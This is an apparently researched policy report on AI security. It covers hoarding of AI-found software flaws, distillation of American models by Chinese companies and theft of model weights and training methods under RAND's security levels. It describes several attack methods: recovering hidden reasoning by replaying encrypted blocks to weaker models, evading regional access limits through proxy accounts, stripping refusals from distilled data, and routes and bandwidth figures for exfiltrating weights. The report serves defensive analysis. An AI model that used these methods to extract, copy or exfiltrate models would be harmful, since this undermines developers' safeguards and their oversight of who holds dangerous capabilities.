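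Neither case shows how often different people find the same flaw, because people write about surprising coincidences and not about the flaws nobody else found. The shop's flaw was also probably much easier to find than one that would interest the NSA. The Linux researchers may have been looking in the same place because a similar flaw had appeared a week earlier.

In Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), the security company Xint says its own AI system reproduced several of Mythos's discoveries and found 12 more zero-days in the same software. Xint sells such tools, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, and reproducing a known discovery is easier than making it first. If Mythos missed the other 12, two good systems can search the same code and find different flaws, so an agency could keep secret a flaw that other AI systems had missed.

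An agency could measure how many of the software flaws it keeps secret an adversary could also find. It could take 100 flaws that its best model had found, then give the same software to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. If the second model found 20 of them, an adversary could find at least a fifth of the agency's secret flaws. The test would be cheap, and the agency could repeat it whenever a better open model appeared.

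Hoarding also depends on software makers leaving flaws in place. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that companies could use AI to find and patch flaws continuously, leaving governments with fewer to exploit. That seems plausible for phones and browsers, whose makers can update them quickly, but less likely for old servers and industrial machines. Programmers will also keep introducing flaws in new code.

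Repairs are also still slow. In a spring 2026 commentary, Xint said that makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found. A spy can often keep using a flaw after others learn of it, as WannaCry showed. Rediscovery weakens the defensive case for secrecy more, because once an adversary knows the flaw, secrecy only stops the agency's own side from fixing it.

AI may also reduce the need for a stockpile. An agency that can find a new flaw in a target's software within days has less reason to keep one for five years, and an exploit it never stored can't leak as EternalBlue did. If rediscovery has become much faster, the agencies should at least review retained flaws more often than once a year. If outsiders rediscovered 50% of those flaws a year, they would have found roughly one in nine after two months.

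## How can a rival copy a model by questioning it?

A rival can copy some of a frontier model's abilities without breaking into the developer's computers. It can open accounts like any other customer, ask the model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. China's government called the accusation baseless.

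### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) traces it to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his colleagues trained a small model on a larger one's labels. Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced the terms "teacher" and "student" in 2015. DistilBERT, a student model from 2019, was 40% smaller than its teacher and kept 97% of its performance.

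A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and, for simplicity, only three words are possible.

| Next word | Teacher | Student before training |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 60% |
| Sydney | 8% | 30% |
| Melbourne | 2% | 10% |

The training software measures how far the student is from the teacher with a loss, where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and qᵢ is the student's:

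L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss here is 0.60, using natural logarithms. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, which reaches its minimum of 0.38 when the two columns match. The student also learns which wrong answer is closer to being right, because the teacher gives Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%.

Those small probabilities have little effect on the loss, so Hinton's method first evens them out. If zᵢ is the teacher's raw score for word i, then

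pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is called the temperature. At T = 1 the teacher's probabilities are the ones in the table, and at T = 2 they become 69%, 21% and 10%. The software applies the same temperature to the student. The full loss usually adds a second term for the correct word c, taken from ordinary training data:

L = αT² × (−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − α) × (−log q_c)

α sets the balance between imitating the teacher and getting the right answer. T² makes up for the smaller adjustments that a high temperature produces. q_c is the student's probability at T = 1.

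### What a customer can do with text alone

API customers normally receive text without the probabilities. A customer who gets the answer "Canberra" can't see that Sydney had 8%. Customers could estimate the probabilities by asking a hundred times and counting the replies, but this doesn't work for long answers, because after the first few words too few replies match to give useful counts.

A distiller therefore collects pairs of questions and answers. For a question x and an answer made up of the words y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

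L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term depends on how likely the student was to write the teacher's next word, given the question and the answer so far. Averaged over many answers, this loss pushes the student in the same direction as the classic loss at T = 1, because each word appears in the teacher's answers about as often as its probability implies. But a single answer is a noisy sample, so the distiller needs many.

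The teacher model can also score several answers written by the student, which is then trained to make the better ones more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude in this way. A student trained on scores could in principle overtake its teacher, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one.

### Why the reasoning is worth so much

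Suppose a programmer asks a model why a program crashes, and it replies with a one-line fix. A student model trained on that reply gets one example of a correct line. The original model's reasoning before it answered might include the files it checked and the explanations it ruled out, so training on that reasoning gives the student examples of how to look for a fault.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now hide most of their models' reasoning to make the models harder to copy, but a rival can ask for a substitute. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Reasoning produced this way may be plausible but differ from how the model actually reached the answer.

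In early July 2026 researchers also recovered models' real reasoning. To avoid storing this reasoning, a provider may send it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. The researchers put such blocks into requests to weaker models from the same provider, and those models wrote the reasoning out in plain text. The provider's own system decrypted the blocks, so the researchers didn't have to break the encryption. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the method worked on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and stopped working after the researchers told them about it. Anthropic says Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3, used a similar method on Claude.

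To test how much the exact reasoning helps, OpenAI trained two copies of one student on a teacher's coding and defensive security work, one with the exact reasoning and the other with the summaries that users get. The first copy usually did better after the initial training. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reported that after further training, the first copy was ahead only at the highest level of computing power tested, and the other copy did better at lower levels. OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning may limit the spread of hacking ability. That could be true, but the results suggest that a rival can learn a good deal from the summaries too.

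### What the copy lacks

Distillation doesn't reveal the teacher's weights, because many different sets of weights could produce the same answers. The student may also differ from the teacher in design or size. A rival who stole the weights would have the whole model, but distillation transfers only what the student learns from the answers to the rival's questions. A million questions about programming may improve the student's programming but do little for its medical knowledge. The rival also needs a capable student to begin with, and enough chips to train it.

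Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that foreign companies could not replicate the original models' full capabilities through distillation but could sell similar models for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation also gets around the defences companies have built to protect their models' weights.

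The student doesn't automatically get the teacher's safeguards. Some are separate programs that screen requests, and a distiller can delete any refusals before training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student trained on harmless coding and defensive work may learn skills that also help an attacker. This is probably a better reason for a security agency to worry than an American company's lost sales.

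### The September advisory

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

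Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and other American developers also restrict access by region. The agencies say the companies got around these restrictions with "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass requests on to the American model and hide where they came from. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. This saves money because a subscriber pays a flat fee, while an API customer pays by the token. If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

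The agencies say all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". That stops well short of saying that Beijing ordered or paid for it.

Some of the agencies' details don't fit together. They say DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of those models includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 had been available since January 2025. Perhaps the agencies meant later updates to R1 and V3, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These slips are a reason to be careful with the specifics, though they don't refute the main accusation.

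### What the AI companies counted

The American developers had already published figures of their own.

| Source | Who it blames | Requests or exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for these three companies together |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | See above |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | See above |
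| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 25,000 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 |
| OpenAI, on July 2026 | People linked to Moonshot, and possibly others | 16,000 attempts to extract reasoning | Over 4,000 |

Anthropic's February figures imply an average of under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so the campaigns stand out only when someone compares accounts. Anthropic saw similar prompts arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

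Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch to a new model, but rarely across thousands of accounts at once.

Outsiders can't check the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has used its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in how its findings are read. OpenAI was more tentative about the July campaign, saying that the attempts had not necessarily succeeded and that it wasn't sure one group was behind them all.

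### How China replied

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the September advisory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry answered within a day. It said the accusation had no basis in evidence or law, and called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including on Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, as National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reported. The ministry had made much the same argument in July, when it denied that Chinese companies had distilled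 American models while arguing that everyone distils, according to a translators' note in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026).

The ministry has a point about American companies. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights, so nobody needs a fake account to use it. The ministry's argument therefore supports distillation in general, but it is a much weaker defence of using tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts.

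### Is it theft?

The easiest legal claim is breach of contract. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services to build competing products or train AI models, according to a passage a reader quoted under the forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. The reader joked about having used Claude to help fine-tune an open model, which suggests that many ordinary customers could break such a rule. A developer can close accounts, but it would have trouble suing a company in China that had signed up under false names.

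Theft of trade secrets is a more serious charge and harder to prove. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that each answer a distiller collects is the kind of output any legitimate user could get, however many the distiller collects. The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a rival used software to copy insurance quotes in bulk from a public website. An American appeals court held that this could be improper even though each quote was free to see. LawAI doubts that the ruling extends to distillation. One likely difference is that someone with enough quotes can reproduce the database they came from, but can't reproduce a model's weights from any number of its answers.

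LawAI added that the case would change if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning, but said it had seen no evidence of that. Anthropic has since said that Moonshot did this. If Anthropic could prove it in court, it would have a much better trade-secret claim than it has over ordinary answers.

Distillation with the owner's permission is neither theft nor a breach of contract. As recently as October 2024, OpenAI was encouraging customers to distil its models through its API. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes "authorized" from "adversarial" distillation. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a developer has to judge by who is asking and what they plan to do with the answers.

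### How much of China's progress does it explain?

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the six companies' strategy, basing this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic says only that Chinese progress depends on it "in significant part". Scale is weak evidence for either claim. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that quantity is a crude measure, because training on a teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse. Getting any benefit from those answers is itself a research problem.

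DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would total 750 million tokens if each contained 5,000, which is a generous estimate. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 20,000 times as many. But distilled answers are much more useful per token than ordinary web pages. DeepSeek greatly improved several small models with about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones could noticeably improve a particular skill, though they couldn't replace the rest of the training.

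The agencies also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report did say that the figure excluded earlier research. But the exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost only about $11,000, at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. The agencies must either mean much bigger purchases or be counting what American companies spent to develop the copied abilities.

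In a more recent case, the agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 about five weeks later, on 16 July. Five weeks is long enough to improve a nearly finished model but too short to build one, so most of Kimi K3's ability must have come from elsewhere, possibly in part from earlier American models.

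The progress of new Chinese models during 2027 may be a better test. If distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, and American developers have made it much harder, those models should fall further behind. If they keep pace, either distillation mattered less than the agencies think or the companies have found another way to get the data.

### Catching distillers without hurting customers

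The agencies tell developers to look for accounts that run continuously, new subscriptions that hit their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. They also recommend stricter identity checks and want developers, cloud companies and API resellers to share what they find, since each may see only part of a campaign.

Their most contentious advice is to alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists ways to do this, such as giving correct information with less reasoning or in an inconsistent style. A developer could also switch the suspect to a weaker model without telling them. Secrecy helps because a distiller who knows an account is under suspicion will open another one.

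Safeguards in Anthropic's Fable 5 could degrade answers to suspected distillers without telling them, and researchers objected. On 11 June 2026, Anthropic said it would instead visibly send requests flagged by its safeguards for frontier AI development to an older model (WinBuzzer, 2026). Three months later, the agencies recommended degrading answers without telling the user.

The researchers had good reason to object, because someone testing a model's safety may send thousands of similar questions overnight, which looks very much like distillation. If the developer secretly weakened the answers, the tester might conclude that the model was less dangerous than it is. The agencies advise developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a developer can't warn testers it doesn't know about, such as a graduate student with an ordinary account.

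Anthropic says its system for protecting Claude's reasoning has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but the base-rate problem from intrusion detection still applies. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and the system flags 90% of the distillers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 22,500 distillers and about 10,000 honest customers, so roughly three in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. This makes repeated attempts expensive, but honest customers could also be charged for requests blocked by mistake.

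The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's output to make it harder for a rival to learn from. Every customer would get less accurate answers unless the developer already knew which customers to target.

Protecting the hidden reasoning harms customers less, because they never had access to it. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic said in October that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times less reasoning than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Neither company has published an independent check of these results. Distillers can still train on ordinary answers, and some foreign buyers now get these by purchasing logs of other people's conversations. This practice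 is very hard to stop because the accounts behind the logs are genuine.

### Bills, memos and threats

On 22 April 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. If it became law, the bill would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security (2026). On 23 April Kratsios issued his White House memorandum, promising to share information with companies, develop best practices and explore ways to hold distillers accountable.

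The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to The Express Tribune's *US flags DeepSeek, Chinese firms over AI theft allegations* (2026). By July, after the release of Kimi K3, the US government was threatening Chinese AI companies with investigations and sanctions.

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the April plan would frighten anyone in China. The low cost of distillation supports his view. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges, again at 5,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, would have cost about $2.2 million. Alibaba could easily afford ten times that if better defences raised the price. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that technical measures alone probably won't remove the incentive to distil models and that the government may need broader policies.

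The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that a badly written law might criminalise ordinary benchmarking, or stop American developers from distilling while foreign ones carried on. In testimony to the Senate, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) preferred measures such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse of their models, which also help against other threats. She also warned that companies must not use fear of copying as an excuse to withhold information about their models' risks from governments and the public.

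## How could a state steal the model itself, and what would stop it?

A state that stole the weights would have the whole model, which distillation can't provide, and would pay only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

There is no confirmed public case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. That is only mildly reassuring, because the owner might not notice such a theft, and many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Concern about such theft therefore rests mostly on expert judgement and on thefts of other kinds of secrets.

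### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and sorted 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights into nine groups. Two of the examples below are hypothetical. The rest come from RAND, which files some of them under other groups because real attacks tend to combine several routes.

| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
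| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Hackers got into the password manager LastPass through an employee's home computer, where a program lacked a patch more than two years old |
| Stealing or guessing logins | 4 | A teenager allegedly tricked his way into Uber |
| Breaking the login system itself | 4 | Hackers obtained a secret key and forged logins to the Outlook accounts of dozens of organisations |
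| Going around the main defences | 3 | A researcher keeps a poorly protected copy of the weights on a laptop (hypothetical) |
| Attacks specific to AI, including distillation | 5 | A malicious prompt makes the server that runs the model execute the attacker's code (hypothetical) |
| Reaching isolated networks or intercepting signals | 3 | A mechanic reportedly carried the Stuxnet malware into Iran's Natanz nuclear plant on a USB drive |
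| Getting physical access | 7 | A $180 USB cable gives whoever planted it full remote control of a device |
| Going through suppliers | 3 | Thieves reached the American retailer Target's network through its heating and ventilation system |
| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade |

A thief needs only one chain of these routes to work, so excellent software security does not make up for a careless supplier. RAND judged that eight of the routes were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but open to states. A company that has defended itself only against criminals may not have considered those eight.

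The experts agreed that insiders were a major risk. Spies can recruit them more easily by hiding who they work for. An engineer who would never knowingly help a foreign government might give files to someone posing as a campaigner for slower AI development, or accept money to try out a "demo product" that turns out to be malware.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of defence

RAND sorts attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level to match each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

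| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Size of the operation | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step logins, limited access, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, physical login keys, records of all sensitive actions, outside testers |
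| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with access | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, two people to approve sensitive changes |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted even while in use, vetting of investors |
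| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, severe limits on suppliers |

A company at SL3 can still rent machines from a cloud provider, buy ordinary chips and sell access to its model over the internet. But it has to assume that one employee is hostile or that an attacker holds a zero-day, so it needs two independent layers of security.

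A company at SL5 has to assume a much more capable attacker, who may have many zero-days, a tampered chip in the data centre, and an agent trained for years before the company hired him. Critical protections therefore can't depend on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware, a change that begins at SL4. Security also takes priority over keeping the service running. If something breaks on the isolated network, engineers aren't allowed to plug in an outside laptop to find the fault, even if the model stays offline for a week.

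RAND calls for four independent layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, independently of the others, two layers would let through 25% of attempts, four about 6%, and eight about 0.4%. Real layers are rarely that independent, since one senior administrator may be able to switch off several.

RAND defines each of its first four security levels as a system that can "likely" stop a given class of attacker. It defines the fifth, SL5, only as a system that could plausibly be claimed to stop most operations by its class of attacker. In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

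### How long does it take to move a terabyte?

The size of a frontier model is one of the few advantages a defender has. The time needed to send a file is

seconds = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, which is ordinary for an office, would take a little over two hours.

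| Limit on outgoing data | Whole model, 1 terabyte | Useful part, 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The last column is there because a thief may not need the whole file. A model often still works fairly well when each weight is rounded to four bits, or half a byte. Many models also consist of separate parts, only some of which work on any given word, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. For a model with a trillion weights, a quarter of them at half a byte each is 125 gigabytes. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of the file's size.

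At 1 megabit a second, a theft would use less bandwidth than a typical video call, and a security team could easily miss it. The case for a hard limit built into the equipment is that it holds even if nobody notices the thief. In RAND's example, researchers can send any code and data to a server, but it returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. (RAND says this is about 100 bits a second, but it is about 100 bytes.) At that rate, 3.5 gigabytes could leave in a year, or 0.35% of the terabyte.

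RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take a terabyte. But an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take it in 20 months, or the 100-gigabyte version in two months. The limit on the number of accounts therefore matters as much as the quota.

A popular public service can't work under such limits. If it sent out 100 million answers a day of about 2,000 characters each, it would send 200 gigabytes a day, and an attacker who could disguise the weights as answers could send a terabyte in five days. The company would have to control what kind of data leaves as well as how much, for instance by putting a simple program in front of the model that passes on only the text the model generates. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether output limits were extremely useful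 and hardly disruptive or useless and crippling. They may have been picturing different systems, because a limit that is practical for a research server would make a chatbot unusable.

Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from walking out with the model on a drive, so a company that relies on these limits has to search people and keep electronic devices out of the room.

### A draft standard for SL5

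In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's highest security level into a list of requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, whose technical side has about 100 people from AI companies, government and data centres. Their draft, dated March and released in May, focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

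A company would do all its work with protected models on a network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside that network are "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can read the weights. Each enclave has to fit in one building, with a hardware limit on outgoing data. Someone has to test and sign every program before it runs there. Researchers and AI models that do research can experiment more freely on the rest of the isolated network.

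The buildings would follow the American government's rules for rooms where staff handle its most sensitive intelligence. They would have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety rules required them. People would enter through two sets of interlocking doors, and at least two cleared people would have to be present at all times. The machines would sit in shielded racks, because computers emit faint radio signals from which a well-equipped spy can extract information. The shielding would have to weaken those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

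The AI chips are harder to protect. In an ordinary server, the main computer can read their memory, so an intruder who controls the computer can copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that receive the weights in encrypted form, decrypt them only internally, and can block the main computer's access. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully do this, because some of their protection depends on the main processor. Commercial chip security also generally doesn't cover physical attacks. Designing new protections takes years, so companies that want them in 2028 have to ask for them well in advance.

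Because this protection bans outside connections, a company could not sell access over the internet to a model kept under it. The draft is meant for an AI company whose models do most of its research and are worth more inside the company than outside it. A developer that earns most of its money from subscriptions would have to sell a weaker model or accept weaker protection for the one it sells.

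Training one model across several sites may also become impossible. The data centres must keep exchanging updates, which can be as large as the model itself, so any limit that stops the weights from leaving also blocks the updates. The draft speculatively suggests that staff could carry encrypted drives between sites once a day. The task force lists this among its open questions, along with whether any private company can vet its employees well enough without access to government records.

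Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI appear in the draft's acknowledgements, as does Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA. Being acknowledged doesn't mean that they endorse the whole draft or that their companies have promised to follow it.

### Protecting what people know

A state may prefer to steal the methods behind a model rather than its weights. Stolen weights give it one model, which will be out of date in a year, while a better training method can improve every model it builds afterwards. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. But using a stolen method requires chips, data and good engineers, which limits the number of likely buyers.

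Training methods are also much harder to protect than weights. Weights can stay on a few servers, but a method exists in code, slides, chat messages and the heads of everyone who works with it. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to explain in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and counted 44 routes for stealing methods, including six that RAND had not listed for weights, such as reading over someone's shoulder, hiring former employees and getting a researcher to talk. The experts worried most about people, and thought that even amateurs could exploit some of the routes, because these depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill.

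The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that nobody knows all of it. At level 2 of this five-level framework, staff informally share sensitive work only with people who need it. At level 3, the company defines formal compartments and controls access to them. At level 4, it also encrypts each compartment separately, so that a planted employee can take the secrets of only one.

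The burden on staff grows quickly at higher security levels. Level 4 restricts foreign travel, requires staff to report relationships, and makes holidays compulsory so that colleagues can spot anything odd while someone is away. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the company may need to house researchers on site. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so these rules would interfere with their work.

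### The theft at Google

The best-documented insider case at an AI company was a theft of know-how. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential details of the data centres where Google trains its models. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account. According to the original indictment, he copied the material into a notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

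A Google engineer took more than 2,000 pages, including designs for the company's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to The Indian Express's *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). While still at Google, he founded an AI company in China, and another Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern use his badge so he would seem to be in the office while he was in China.

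In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August a judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, at the time of the thefts, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

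On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that the standard range was zero to six months, and that the judge thought this too low for such a brazen theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

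The courts have therefore not established that a state was behind the theft, even though Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme and wrote about helping China build computing infrastructure. If prosecutors couldn't prove a state's involvement with the suspect on trial and his files in evidence, they will struggle to do so when the thief has already returned to his own country. Ding's sentence is also unlikely to deter anyone whom a foreign government would reward.

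Limits on outgoing data would not have stopped him. Two thousand pages of plain text come to perhaps 6 megabytes, which could leave in 15 hours under RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. Some of the level 3 measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list would have been more useful, such as restrictions on copying text between programs, or software that checks for confidential material leaving the company.

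### Other leaks and break-ins

Two companies have had model weights leak and could not get them back, though as far as anyone knows spies were not involved. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. That copy used rounded weights, which make a model smaller, and people still found it impressive. RAND warns about this kind of reduced version.

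The confirmed incidents since then have been more ordinary. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, which analysed OpenAI's website traffic, had taken the names and email addresses of some API customers. OpenAI said its own systems were not affected, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

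In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, claiming that he had taken secrets about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The lawsuit does not involve a foreign state, but an employee who can take files to a competitor could also take them to an intelligence service.

None of the incidents since 2025 is known to have exposed a frontier model's weights. But they involved a badly configured system, a careless supplier and an alleged insider, which fit RAND's list well. An attacker would not have needed a zero-day for any of them.

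### Where the companies stand

AI companies don't publish enough about their security for outsiders to grade it. The most direct estimate comes from *Security*, a conference talk by SL5 Task Force co-leader Thiergart (2025). She thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4. Others were well below that. Some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops, which breaks one of RAND's SL2 rules.

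This was the impression of one unusually well-informed person, and it is now a year and a half old. That same month, Anthropic said it had tightened security around its most capable model with more than 100 measures, including early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It did not claim it could stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that would target it specifically. Its stated goal was therefore close to SL3, except that SL3 also covers the most skilled insiders.

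Companies have probably improved their security since then, and have had good reason to, now that their models can break into defended networks. But no frontier developer seems to have published an independent audit against RAND's levels. The 2026 draft standard also treats SL5 as a project for 2028 or 2029, and several parts it requires, including suitable chips, don't exist yet.

### The NSA's security playbook

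In June 2025, members of the US House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have required the NSA's AI Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook". The playbook was to identify which parts of an advanced AI system a foreign state would most want to steal, explain how to protect them, and consider what it would take to build such a system inside a highly secure government facility.

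The bill does not seem to have passed on its own, but a milder version of the idea apparently became law that December in the intelligence section of the annual defence act. That section directs the centre to produce security guidance on the theft and sabotage of AI by foreign states. It's unclear whether the NSA has finished this guidance, or how much of it the public will see.

Guidance of this kind would be voluntary, and companies already have RAND's lists of measures. The NSA could add secret knowledge of how foreign agencies break in, which RAND can't provide. Help with vetting might be even more useful, since Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks would catch an agent trained by a foreign service. But that help would probably require new legal powers as well as a playbook.

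### Is SL5 worth attempting?

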